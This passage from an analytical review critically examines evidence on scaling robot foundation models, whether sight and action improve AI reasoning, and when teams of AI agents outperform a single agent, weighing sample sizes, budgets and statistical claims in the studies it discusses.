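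A lower prediction error doesn't always mean a better robot, and the Tsinghua group found that this kind of measure often didn't match real performance. Generalist ran blind comparisons on real robots, and success rose with more pretraining even when the models got only 5.6 hours of data on the task. It doesn't say how many trials it ran. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, needed more than 550 hours of data on those tasks in addition to the pretraining.

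The company concludes that quality and variety of data matter more than volume, but its published evidence for this is weak. It compared models pretrained on eight datasets from different suppliers and collection methods, and their prediction errors were all within about 5% of one another. It's hard to know how such a small difference would affect a robot's performance.

Generalist announced GEN-1 in April 2026, with over half a million hours of pretraining data and about one hour of robot data per task. The headline was that average success had reached 99%, up from 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining. These averages match the three tasks for which the company gives separate figures:

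| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The gap between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining helps, because Generalist compared versions of the same model with and without it. The gain from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but also new algorithms, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Any of these could account for much of the gain.

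Generalist also reports long runs without human help, including runs of 100 phones, more than 200 boxes and 1,800 blocks. A system that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of packing 100 phones in a row, so the phone run alone isn't enough to tell a 97% success rate from a 99% one. The block run is much stronger evidence of reliability, though the task is simpler. Generalist says some tasks it tried didn't reach 99%, but doesn't list them.

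Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, comes closer to a general robot. Someone records one demonstration of a new task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and places it in the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task without any change to the model's weights. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%, whereas previous robot models typically needed tens of thousands of steps.

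GPT-3 stood out among language models because it could learn from an example in memory, and Generalist says it didn't train for the ability here either. This is probably the most striking result from scaling physical data. It's less clear how new the tasks were. The company says it didn't deliberately include them in the pretraining data, but half a million hours of household and factory work probably includes many examples of people handling jars. Generalist says the process resembles "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". That would still be very useful in a factory, but it's a weaker claim than learning a skill from nothing.

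### When human video starts to help

Generalist trains its models on data from people first, then on data from robots. Kareer and colleagues, from Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology, reversed the order to find out how much robot data a model needs before it can learn from video of people.

They started with six versions of the model. One had no robot pretraining, four were pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety in the company's data for the robot arms used in the tests, and the sixth added data from many other robots. They then trained each version on robot demonstrations of a related task, with or without a total of 14 hours of video from people wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software worked out the position of each hand from the video, so they could train the model on the human data as if it came from another kind of robot.

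Each of the four main tests included something that only the human video had shown. They ran between 20 and 40 trials per experiment. With the fullest pretraining, the scores were:

| Test | Shown only in human video | Robot data only | With human video | Change in reasoning errors | Change in dexterity errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% | 39% to 6% | 29% to 23% |
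| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% | 62% to 23% | 12% to 26% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% | 39% to 13% | 61% to 65% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% | 52% to 50% | 43% to 15% |

The egg scores are the share of eggs sorted correctly, and the robot without the video placed them more or less at random.

Versions with none or 25% of the robot pretraining got no benefit from the human video. The benefit became substantial at 75% and grew further with data from other robots. Physical Intelligence's post *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) compares this to abilities that appear in language models only above a certain scale. The spice and dresser tests used all-or-nothing scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden, as it does with language models. The other two tests gave partial credit, so the jump is less likely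 to come only from the scoring.

With only 20 to 40 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points, so the gain on the spice rack is fairly reliable and the gain on the dresser less so. Kareer and colleagues also report the amount of robot pretraining as a percentage rather than in hours, so other labs can't tell how much data they would need to reach the threshold.

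The egg test bears most directly on scaling. More robot pretraining soon stopped helping the model that hadn't seen the video, because none of the robot data covered sorting by colour. But the more pretraining a model had, the more it learned from the video.

In the first three tests, the video mainly taught the robot what to do, and the robot attempted the wrong step far less often. The video did little to improve the robot's movements, except that the robot also learned to place the eggs more carefully. On the dresser, dexterity errors became more common, perhaps because the robot now got far enough to make them. Video was nearly as good as data from the same robot for the eggs and the dresser, but much worse for clearing a table.

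### Predicting the scene as well as the movement

Supporters of world models think a robot should also learn what happens when things move. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, which predicts summaries of a scene instead of its pixels, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new settings.

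Those are good results for so little robot data, but the tasks are short. 上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026), a Chinese press article on world models, says it isn't clear whether V-JEPA 2's summaries are good enough for planning in open environments. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on such models, told the outlet that the biggest problem is knowing whether a summary has kept the information needed for later planning.

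NVIDIA's DreamZero does generate the pixels. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) classes it as a *world-action model*, meaning that it predicts future observations together with the robot's movements. Ye and colleagues, who built it, write its job as the product of two predictions:

P(video, actions | past, instruction, body) = P(video | past, instruction, body) × P(actions | past and predicted video, body)

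The model generates a video of what doing the task would look like and predicts the movements that would produce it. One network learns both parts together. After each block of movements, real camera images replace the generated ones, so mistakes in the video don't build up.

DreamZero has 14 billion parameters and is built on a video-generation model, so it starts with knowledge of how things move, learned from web video. Ye and colleagues trained it on about 500 hours of robot data, mostly varied activity instead of repeated demonstrations. With the same number of hours, varied data worked better than repetition, which agrees with the Tsinghua result. Larger video models also led to better robot control, but at the expense of speed. The first version had to be made 38 times faster to produce seven blocks of movement a second.

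According to Xia and Wong, DreamZero completed 39.5% of the task on average across ten tasks missing from its training, while a vision-language-action model trained from scratch on the same type of robot, with no earlier robot experience, completed less than 1%. Ye and colleagues claim that DreamZero made a bit more than twice as much progress on new tasks and in new environments as the best vision-language-action models that did have earlier robot experience. When both kinds of model got extra training on a particular task, the lead in new environments shrank to 10%. Average progress also doesn't show how often a robot finishes a task, since a robot could average 40% without finishing any.

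The most useful result for other labs may be how little data DreamZero needs to adapt. Ye and colleagues adapted it to a different robot using 30 minutes of data. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video from another robot, increased its progress on new tasks by over 42% in relative terms. The human video had no accompanying movement data, whereas Kareer and colleagues had to reconstruct hand positions.

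It's too early to say whether predicting video is the better design. Xia and Wong report that Physical Intelligence once expected world models to generalise much better to new tasks, and that they did until the company's own vision-language-action model caught up after training on more data. If that is right, at least part of the world models' early advantage came from data, because they had already learned about motion from web video.

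### Who does the measuring

The teams that built these systems ran the tests behind every success rate given here. The robotics news site humanoid.guide noted that GEN-1.5 was announced without independent validation. The companies also chose the tasks, the objects and when to stop filming. One company's 99% therefore can't be compared directly with another's 39.5%, though both numbers may be accurate.

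Anyone with a computer can run the shared tests for language models, but testing a robot requires a robot, a room and someone to reset the objects. Xia and Wong argue that the lack of a mature common test is a main reason robotics hasn't settled on one method. They also warn that developers can tune models to the few tests that exist, which mostly cover simple actions like picking up known objects.

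RoboArena, launched in 2025, is a promising attempt to fix this. People compare two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, a method borrowed from chatbot rankings. It works only with one standard robot set-up and covers few tasks so far, and Xia and Wong describe its rankings as still changing a lot. NVIDIA released DreamZero's weights and code for running it on RoboArena, so outsiders can check the model, which they can't do when a company keeps its model private.

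### How much of this is scaling

The evidence so far suggests that robots have become more general in much the same way language models did. Varied data, larger networks and pretraining all helped, in several labs and with different designs. Even Danijar Hafner, who leads work on the Dreamer 4 world model at Google DeepMind, told 上观新闻 that robotics already has the method and now needs data, computing power and scale.

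The robots learned less from their own physical experience than advocates of embodiment might expect. Generalist pretrained its models on recordings of people, DreamZero began with web video, and the Tsinghua policies would barely have worked without pretraining on still images. In each case, most of the learning came from watching or imitating, whereas Paolo and colleagues argue that a system must act and see the results for itself. Reinforcement learning on the robot helped GEN-1 work faster than its human demonstrators, which supports learning by doing, but Generalist hasn't published what the model achieves without it. The results also give LeCun some support, since the models got this knowledge from recordings of the physical world rather than from text alone.

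Scaling hasn't yet enabled robots to do much beyond what someone has shown them. In August 2026, Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, still called weak generalisation the biggest bottleneck in the field, according to 上观新闻. The egg sorter needed a demonstration of sorting, and DreamZero usually stopped well short of finishing tasks it hadn't practised. More varied data may fix this, as it did for new rooms and objects. But dexterity improved less than understanding in most of Kareer and colleagues' tests. Xia and Wong report that some researchers think robots will also need touch and a sense of their own position, which video doesn't record.

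Generalist makes the larger claim that only experience of the physical world will let machines make sense of "all the knowledge on Wikipedia". The tests it published for its three models measure only how well the models handle objects, so they don't show whether that experience improved anything else.

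## Experiments on whether sight and action improve reasoning

Generalist's claim about Wikipedia implies that a model that has seen or handled things should do better at tasks that need no body, such as reasoning or mathematics, than an equally well-trained model that has only read about them. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by measuring what models learn from text alone, comparing the inner workings of language and vision models, and training models on games before testing them on unrelated problems.

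### What text teaches

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words for qualities such as how exciting they are or how much people experience the things they name through touch. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four language models to rate about 4,442 of the same words on 18 qualities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also been trained on images. Six of the qualities concerned the senses, and five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a flower with their hands or torso. Seven were more general, such as whether a word is positive.

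People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model differed from individual people more than people differ from one another. They found no evidence that it did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general qualities, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. All six such results on the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

They suggest that the results on movement may be poor either because people seldom describe movements in writing or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, fuller descriptions might close the gap.

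Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in improvement. It explained only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 also came closer to people on qualities that images can't convey directly. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the correlation with human ratings for sight rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4, while the correlation for movements of the foot and leg rose from 0.38 to 0.58. The two models also differed in ways other than training on images, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of visual training.

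The study also measures resemblance to people rather than ability. A model can misjudge how much people use their torsos to experience a flower and still solve equations.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) used a more open-ended test, in which 21 models listed the properties of abstract concepts. The models differed greatly and consistently from people in how they grounded these concepts in experience. The study also found internal features related to the senses, bodily states and social life in Google's Gemma models, so language models may know more about bodily experience than they mention unprompted.

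Text teaches models some facts about the physical world. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models represent colour words so that the distances between them closely match how similar the colours look to people, and that the match improves as models grow. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the result and also got roughly the same layout from images, by recording which colours tend to appear near each other.

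Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found similar evidence for space in 2023. They showed that a linear formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of Llama 2, a family of text-only models. Huh and colleagues also cite work in which language models wrote code to draw pictures, and the pictures were good enough to train a decent vision system.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

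A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar inputs usually get similar lists. Huh and colleagues propose that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to different shadows of the same world.

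Their mathematical argument starts from a simplified world made up of separate events, each with exactly one photograph and one sentence. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of items that occur close together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, its best solution is to represent similarity as

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their individual probabilities. If beaches and gulls occur together five times as often as chance predicts, the ratio is 5 in both photographs and sentences, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities without sharing data.

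Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect something similar from real networks. Fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for only a few. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend to favour simple solutions.

If they are right, a body would be useful but unnecessary. They say that scaling is sufficient but not always efficient, and that learning from several senses may mainly reduce the amount of data a model needs. They also expect images to improve language models, at some exchange rate between pixels and words. Without that exchange rate, LeCun's comparison of a child's visual input with a model's text doesn't mean much, and nobody in this debate has supplied it.

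The argument strictly holds only if each kind of data carries the same information. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Movement may be another exception, since people rarely write down how hard they grip a cup. Huh and colleagues also note that robotics hasn't yet shown the same convergence.

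Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was larger for language models that predicted text better. But it reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that was strong or weak agreement.

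### Later tests of the hypothesis

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Many similarity scores rise by chance when a representation contains many numbers relative to the size of the test set. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck.

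Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, to measure how similar the networks' representations were by chance, and then corrected for it. Most of the convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. The same items were still neighbours across networks, but the distances between them differed.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. When the set grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the vision and language models' neighbours fell from 0.135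 to 0.008. Pairs of models that worked with the same kind of data still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets.

When Koepke and colleagues instead fixed the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the benefit stopped at between 100 and 250 words.

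Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including many released since the original study. On several tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models scored higher without becoming more like the vision model, although the old trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. The researchers kept the vision model fixed in this comparison. They got the same result with larger versions of it, but didn't test what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

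*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what models are converging towards. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) found that the choice of images can raise or lower the measured agreement between vision and language, so a single score is hard to interpret without a description of the test set.

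These tests have mixed implications for embodiment. The missing detail suggests that sight offers something larger language models haven't learned from text, which counts against the idea that other senses mainly reduce the amount of data a model needs. But language models also got much better at mathematics without becoming more like vision models, so that improvement didn't seem to require whatever sight adds.

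### Training on images and games

A more direct test is to add sensory training to a model and see whether its reasoning improves. Huh and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that training on images improved performance on language tasks. OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's training, so outsiders can't tell whether the versions with and without images received the same amount.

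In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that accepts images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model had to pick the best and worst next moves on a 10-by-10 board with two snakes. In Rotation, it had to say whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees between two pictures. They used 36,000 examples of each game and no mathematics problems.

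They then tested the model on mathematics questions with pictures, on questions about scenes made of blocks, and on geometry. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Mathematics | Block scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Snake and Rotation | 50.6 | 81.7 | 57.1 |
| Snake with random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
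| Snake described only in text | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| Snake without reasoning instructions | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Imitating correct answers to Snake | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |
| MM-Eureka, trained on mathematics instead | 50.1 | 79.3 | 28.4 |

Some skill clearly transferred, because the random-label control rules out the explanation that any extra training would have helped. The model kept its general visual ability, scoring 72.4 before the training and 72.2 after. Reinforcement learning did far better than imitation on the same game data, which fits Sutton's preference for trial and error.

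But the transfer was much larger for block scenes than for mathematics, where the two games together added 2.9 points. Some of that gain may have come from the wording of the instructions. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o write guidance for Snake that included mathematical advice, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without this guidance, Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points.

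The comparison with MM-Eureka is also less impressive than it looks. Xie and colleagues emphasise a lead of 28.7 points in geometry, but MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the original model scored 45.6%. A drop that large seems more likely to come from a problem with the format of its answers than from a loss of ability. On the other geometry test, MM-Eureka did slightly better than the model trained on games.

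The text-only version of Snake is the most informative result for embodiment. It gave the model the positions of the snakes and apples as coordinates instead of a picture, and still produced about four-fifths of the average gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from working through the rules and positions, which text can describe, although the pictures added something. All three sets of tests used images, so they can't show whether the games improved reasoning about purely written problems.

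*G1* (2025) also used reinforcement learning on visual games. Its 7-billion-parameter models beat much larger models at the games, and the researchers concluded that perception and reasoning improved each other during training. Those gains were on the games, so they don't add to the evidence for transfer to mathematics.

### Separating acting from watching

During training, a separate small network played Snake and recorded the positions, and the model answered a question about one position at a time. Although Xie and colleagues describe their method as game play, the model never had to deal with the result of a bad move. In Rotation, it only compared pictures. The experiment therefore tested learning from reward, but it didn't isolate acting and sensing the consequences, which Paolo and colleagues consider essential.

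None of the other experiments described here isolates the effect of action either. Xu and colleagues compared models that had never acted, and the tests of the Platonic hypothesis compared representations after training. Held and Hein's kitten experiment suggests a better design, because both kittens in each pair saw the same things but only one controlled their movement.

A similar experiment with models would train copies of one model in different ways, using the same amount of computing power for each. One copy would act in a simulator and see the results of its choices. A second would learn to predict what comes next in a recording of the first copy's session, with the same images, actions and rewards. A third would train on written problems, and a fourth would act in a version of the simulator described only in words. The total for each copy would have to include any computing power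 used to run the simulator.

All four copies would then take large, image-free tests unrelated to the simulator, such as written mathematics and logic. With scores near 50%, each copy would need to answer about 2,200 questions for a three-point gap, about the size of the mathematics gain from games, to be twice its standard error. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs, and to try several budgets and model sizes, in case acting helps only after a lot of practice.

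If the copy that acted beat the copy that watched, that would be good evidence that acting teaches something general. If the two tied but both beat the copy trained on written problems, the benefit would come from the images or the simulated world, and recorded video might be a cheaper way to get it. If the text-only simulator worked as well as the visual one, a software agent that runs commands and reads the results could learn the same lessons without a body. If training on written problems worked best at every budget, developers who want better reasoning would have little reason to pay for physical experience, even if it helps robots.

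## Experiments comparing teams of agents with a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a matched-budget experiment in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks, tools and instructions, and varied whether a model worked alone or in a team.

### Four ways to organise a team

A single agent works through a task in one loop, and at each step it can look back at everything it has done. A team splits that record among its agents, so an agent that finds something useful has to condense it into a message, and the others see only that message. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four team layouts, which differ mainly in who can send messages to whom. The table gives averages over all six benchmarks. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

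| Layout | How the agents work | Turns per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a last step joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator hands out work to sub-agents, checks the results and can ask for more | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another over several rounds and settle on an answer | 26.1 | 47.7% |
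| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the sub-agents, which can also message one another | 44.3 | 45.2% |

The independent layout tests parallel work alone, and the others add a checker, a discussion or both. On average, no layout did much better than a single agent, and the independent teams did clearly worse. But the results varied greatly with the kind of task.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

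Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. They used 50 to 100 tasks for four of the benchmarks and only 20 for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which are expensive to run.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer an entry-level analyst's questions | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
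| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| WorkBench | Handle email, calendars and other office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | Run and fix computer systems by typed commands | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
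| PlanCraft | Make items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

The relative change in performance ranged from a gain of 80.8% on the finance questions to a loss of 70.0% in PlanCraft, and averaged a loss of 0.3% across all teams and benchmarks.

The agents' records from one PlanCraft task suggest why. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in the right places and crafting the wall. A centralised team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary.

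Finance questions can be split among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third looks at the business's operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. The single agent searched one source after another and covered too few of them. Amdahl's law predicts a similar difference in speed. Here, covering more sources also made the answers more accurate.

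### Did the teams get the same budget?

Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. The settings they list allowed a single agent at most 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45, because three sub-agents each had three steps in each of up to five rounds.

Their efficiency figures support the same conclusion. The single agent scored 67.7 on success per thousand tokens and the hybrid team scored 13.6, although the two succeeded about equally often, so the hybrid team must have used nearly five times as many tokens. By the same calculation, the centralised team used about three times as many as the single agent. One possible explanation is that the 4,800 tokens cover the agents' own reasoning but not the messages they read.

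The teams that did badly in PlanCraft probably had more computing power than the single agent that beat them, which makes their losses more convincing. The 80.8% gain on the finance questions is less convincing, because a single agent with 45 steps might have read more sources too, and nobody ran that control. The gain is good evidence that dividing up a search is an effective use of extra computing power, but it doesn't show that a team beats one agent given the same amount.

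### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula with 20 parameters to all the results, and used it to draw general rules. The best known is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. It comes from the part of the formula that involves the number of agents, n:

effect of agents = (0.040 − 0.236 × P) × log(1 + n)

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The bracket reaches zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers performance, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead.

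The idea is plausible, but the 45% threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding because the term for single-agent success survived a stricter test, which allows for correlation between results on the same benchmark. But that term only shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. A different term, −0.236, makes a team's advantage shrink, and its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105 under the stricter test, so it is no longer significant by the usual standard.

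They report that the rule matched 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each score comes from 20 tasks, so one extra success moves it by five points. If a single agent scores high by luck, its team will tend to look worse by comparison, and if it scores low by bad luck, its team will tend to look better. Chance alone would therefore produce part of the pattern.

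The benchmark averages don't follow the rule closely either. Decentralised teams gained a little on WorkBench even though the single agent scored well above 45%, and no team layout gained much on Terminal-Bench even though the single agent scored well below it. Whether the work can be divided among agents seems to matter more than how well a single agent does it.

### What an R² of 0.373 means

Kim and colleagues fitted their formula to part of the data and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for about 37% of the variation in results (R² = 0.373).

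A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360. Adding every measure of coordination and all the interactions raises R² by 0.013, much less than its variation of about 0.17 from one part of the data to another. The evidence that these measures improve predictions is therefore very weak.

The design made a better result unlikely. Kim and colleagues used the same values for overhead, message density and so on for a given layout on every benchmark, so these values add little to the formula beyond identifying the layout. Each of the six benchmarks also has a different number of tools, so an apparent effect of tool count may partly reflect other differences between the benchmarks. The claim that teams do worse on tasks with many tools was also no longer statistically significant under the stricter test.

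A formula with a low R² predicts scores badly but can still rank the layouts correctly. Kim and colleagues report that theirs picked the best layout for 87% of the combinations they held back, against 20% for a random choice. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks. When they tried GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, the formula chose the hybrid layout for all three models, and each time another layout did better. The rules are safer to read as a description of these experiments than as a guide to choosing a layout for a new model or task.

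Kim and colleagues give error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work the errors caused, not counts of mistakes. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, which is about 1.2 times as many. Once the formula included the other measures, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

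Error rates are simpler evidence that checking helps. Agents contradicted themselves in 16.8% of cases in independent teams, compared with 9.1% in centralised teams. They left out facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised teams. An orchestrator that reads every agent's work can catch such errors before they reach the final answer.

### Newer models, mixed teams and bigger teams

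The three newer models provide a small test of whether teams still help as models improve. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team layout raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The strongest single agent gained the least, which fits the idea of saturation. These gains are somewhat inflated because Kim and colleagues compared one single-agent score with the best of four team scores. All three models came out in late 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra.

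Minsky's emphasis on variety suggests mixing different models in a team. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on the same benchmark. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralised mixtures scored two points higher, which is too small a difference to mean much with 100 tasks. Most of the mixtures combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so they were a poor test of whether models with different knowledge can complement each other.

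Communication increases quickly as agents are added. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so ten agents would need about 157 turns where a single agent needs seven. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too little room to think. The results of their trial of larger teams are less clear, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

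They also cite earlier work that found limited benefits from teams. Gao and colleagues found that the advantage of teams shrinks as the underlying models improve. Smit and colleagues found that debate between agents doesn't reliably beat asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

### Three votes or one better agent

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use mathematics to work out when a team should beat one agent that gets the whole budget. They consider questions with two possible answers and measure each agent's edge over guessing:

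edge = 2 × accuracy − 1

An agent that guesses has an edge of 0, and one that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2. As long as a single agent's edge is small, it is assumed to grow in proportion to x^β, where x is the agent's computing power and β depends on the model and the task.

As a hypothetical example, suppose three agents are each right 60% of the time, make mistakes independently and take a majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

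The same computing power could instead go to one agent. If β is 0.5, tripling the agent's budget raises its edge from 0.2 to 0.2 × 3^0.5 = 0.346. This gives an accuracy of 67.3%, which is higher than the team's. If β is 0.3, the edge rises only to 0.278 and the accuracy to 63.9%, so the team is more accurate. The two are equally accurate when β is about 0.36.

Copies of one model rarely make independent mistakes, though. Liu and colleagues represent this with a correlation ρ. With probability ρ, all the agents give the same answer, and otherwise they vote independently. The accuracy of the three-agent team is then

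ρ × 60% + (1 − ρ) × 64.8%

| How the tripled budget is spent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, β = 0.5 | 67.3% |
| One agent, β = 0.3 | 63.9% |
| Three agents, independent errors | 64.8% |
| Three agents, correlation 0.2 | 63.8% |
| Three agents, correlation 0.5 | 62.4% |
| Three agents, correlation 0.8 | 61.0% |

A correlation of 0.2 is enough to eliminate the team's lead over the weaker of the two single agents. The calculation also leaves out the resources used to send and read messages, which would further weaken the case for the team.

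More voters would help, but an agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Large teams therefore need layers, like a company with managers. If every three agents send their votes to a manager, and every three managers send theirs to a manager above them, each layer multiplies a small edge by

gain = γ × (ρ + 1.5 × (1 − ρ))

Here γ is the fraction of the edge that remains after one agent passes a message to the next. It falls as agents misread or oversimplify messages. Each layer strengthens the signal, up to a ceiling, if the gain is above 1, but weakens it if the gain is below 1, so that a deep enough team does no better than a coin toss. The sudden change at a gain of 1 is the "phase transition" in the title.

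Suppose ρ is 0.5. If managers misread 5% of the votes, γ is 0.9 and the gain is 1.125, so adding layers moves accuracy towards about 91%. If they misread 12.5%, γ is 0.75 and the gain is 0.94, so adding layers moves accuracy towards 50%, however good the agents at the bottom are. Even in the first case, the team's edge grows only as the number of agents to the power of about 0.11, so one agent with the whole budget would do better unless its β were lower than about 0.11.

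Liu and colleagues also prove that a layered team can't outperform a single decision-maker that reads every agent's message directly. Layers are useful only because one agent can read a limited amount, so longer context windows weaken the case for them.

The theory's predictions were tested in simulations built on the same assumptions, not with language models. The theory also fits voting better than division of labour. The finance team did well because its agents looked in different places, and a vote among agents that had all read the same filing would have added little.

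### Where the gains and failures come from

Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team of agents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. In the team, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the research and gives separate searches to sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. It used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, while the single agent used about four times as many.

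Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a web-browsing test. Much of the advantage of teams may therefore come from using more test-time compute, which teams make convenient. Teams can still be useful because reading hundreds of pages fills a single agent's context window, while sub-agents can each read a share and report back.

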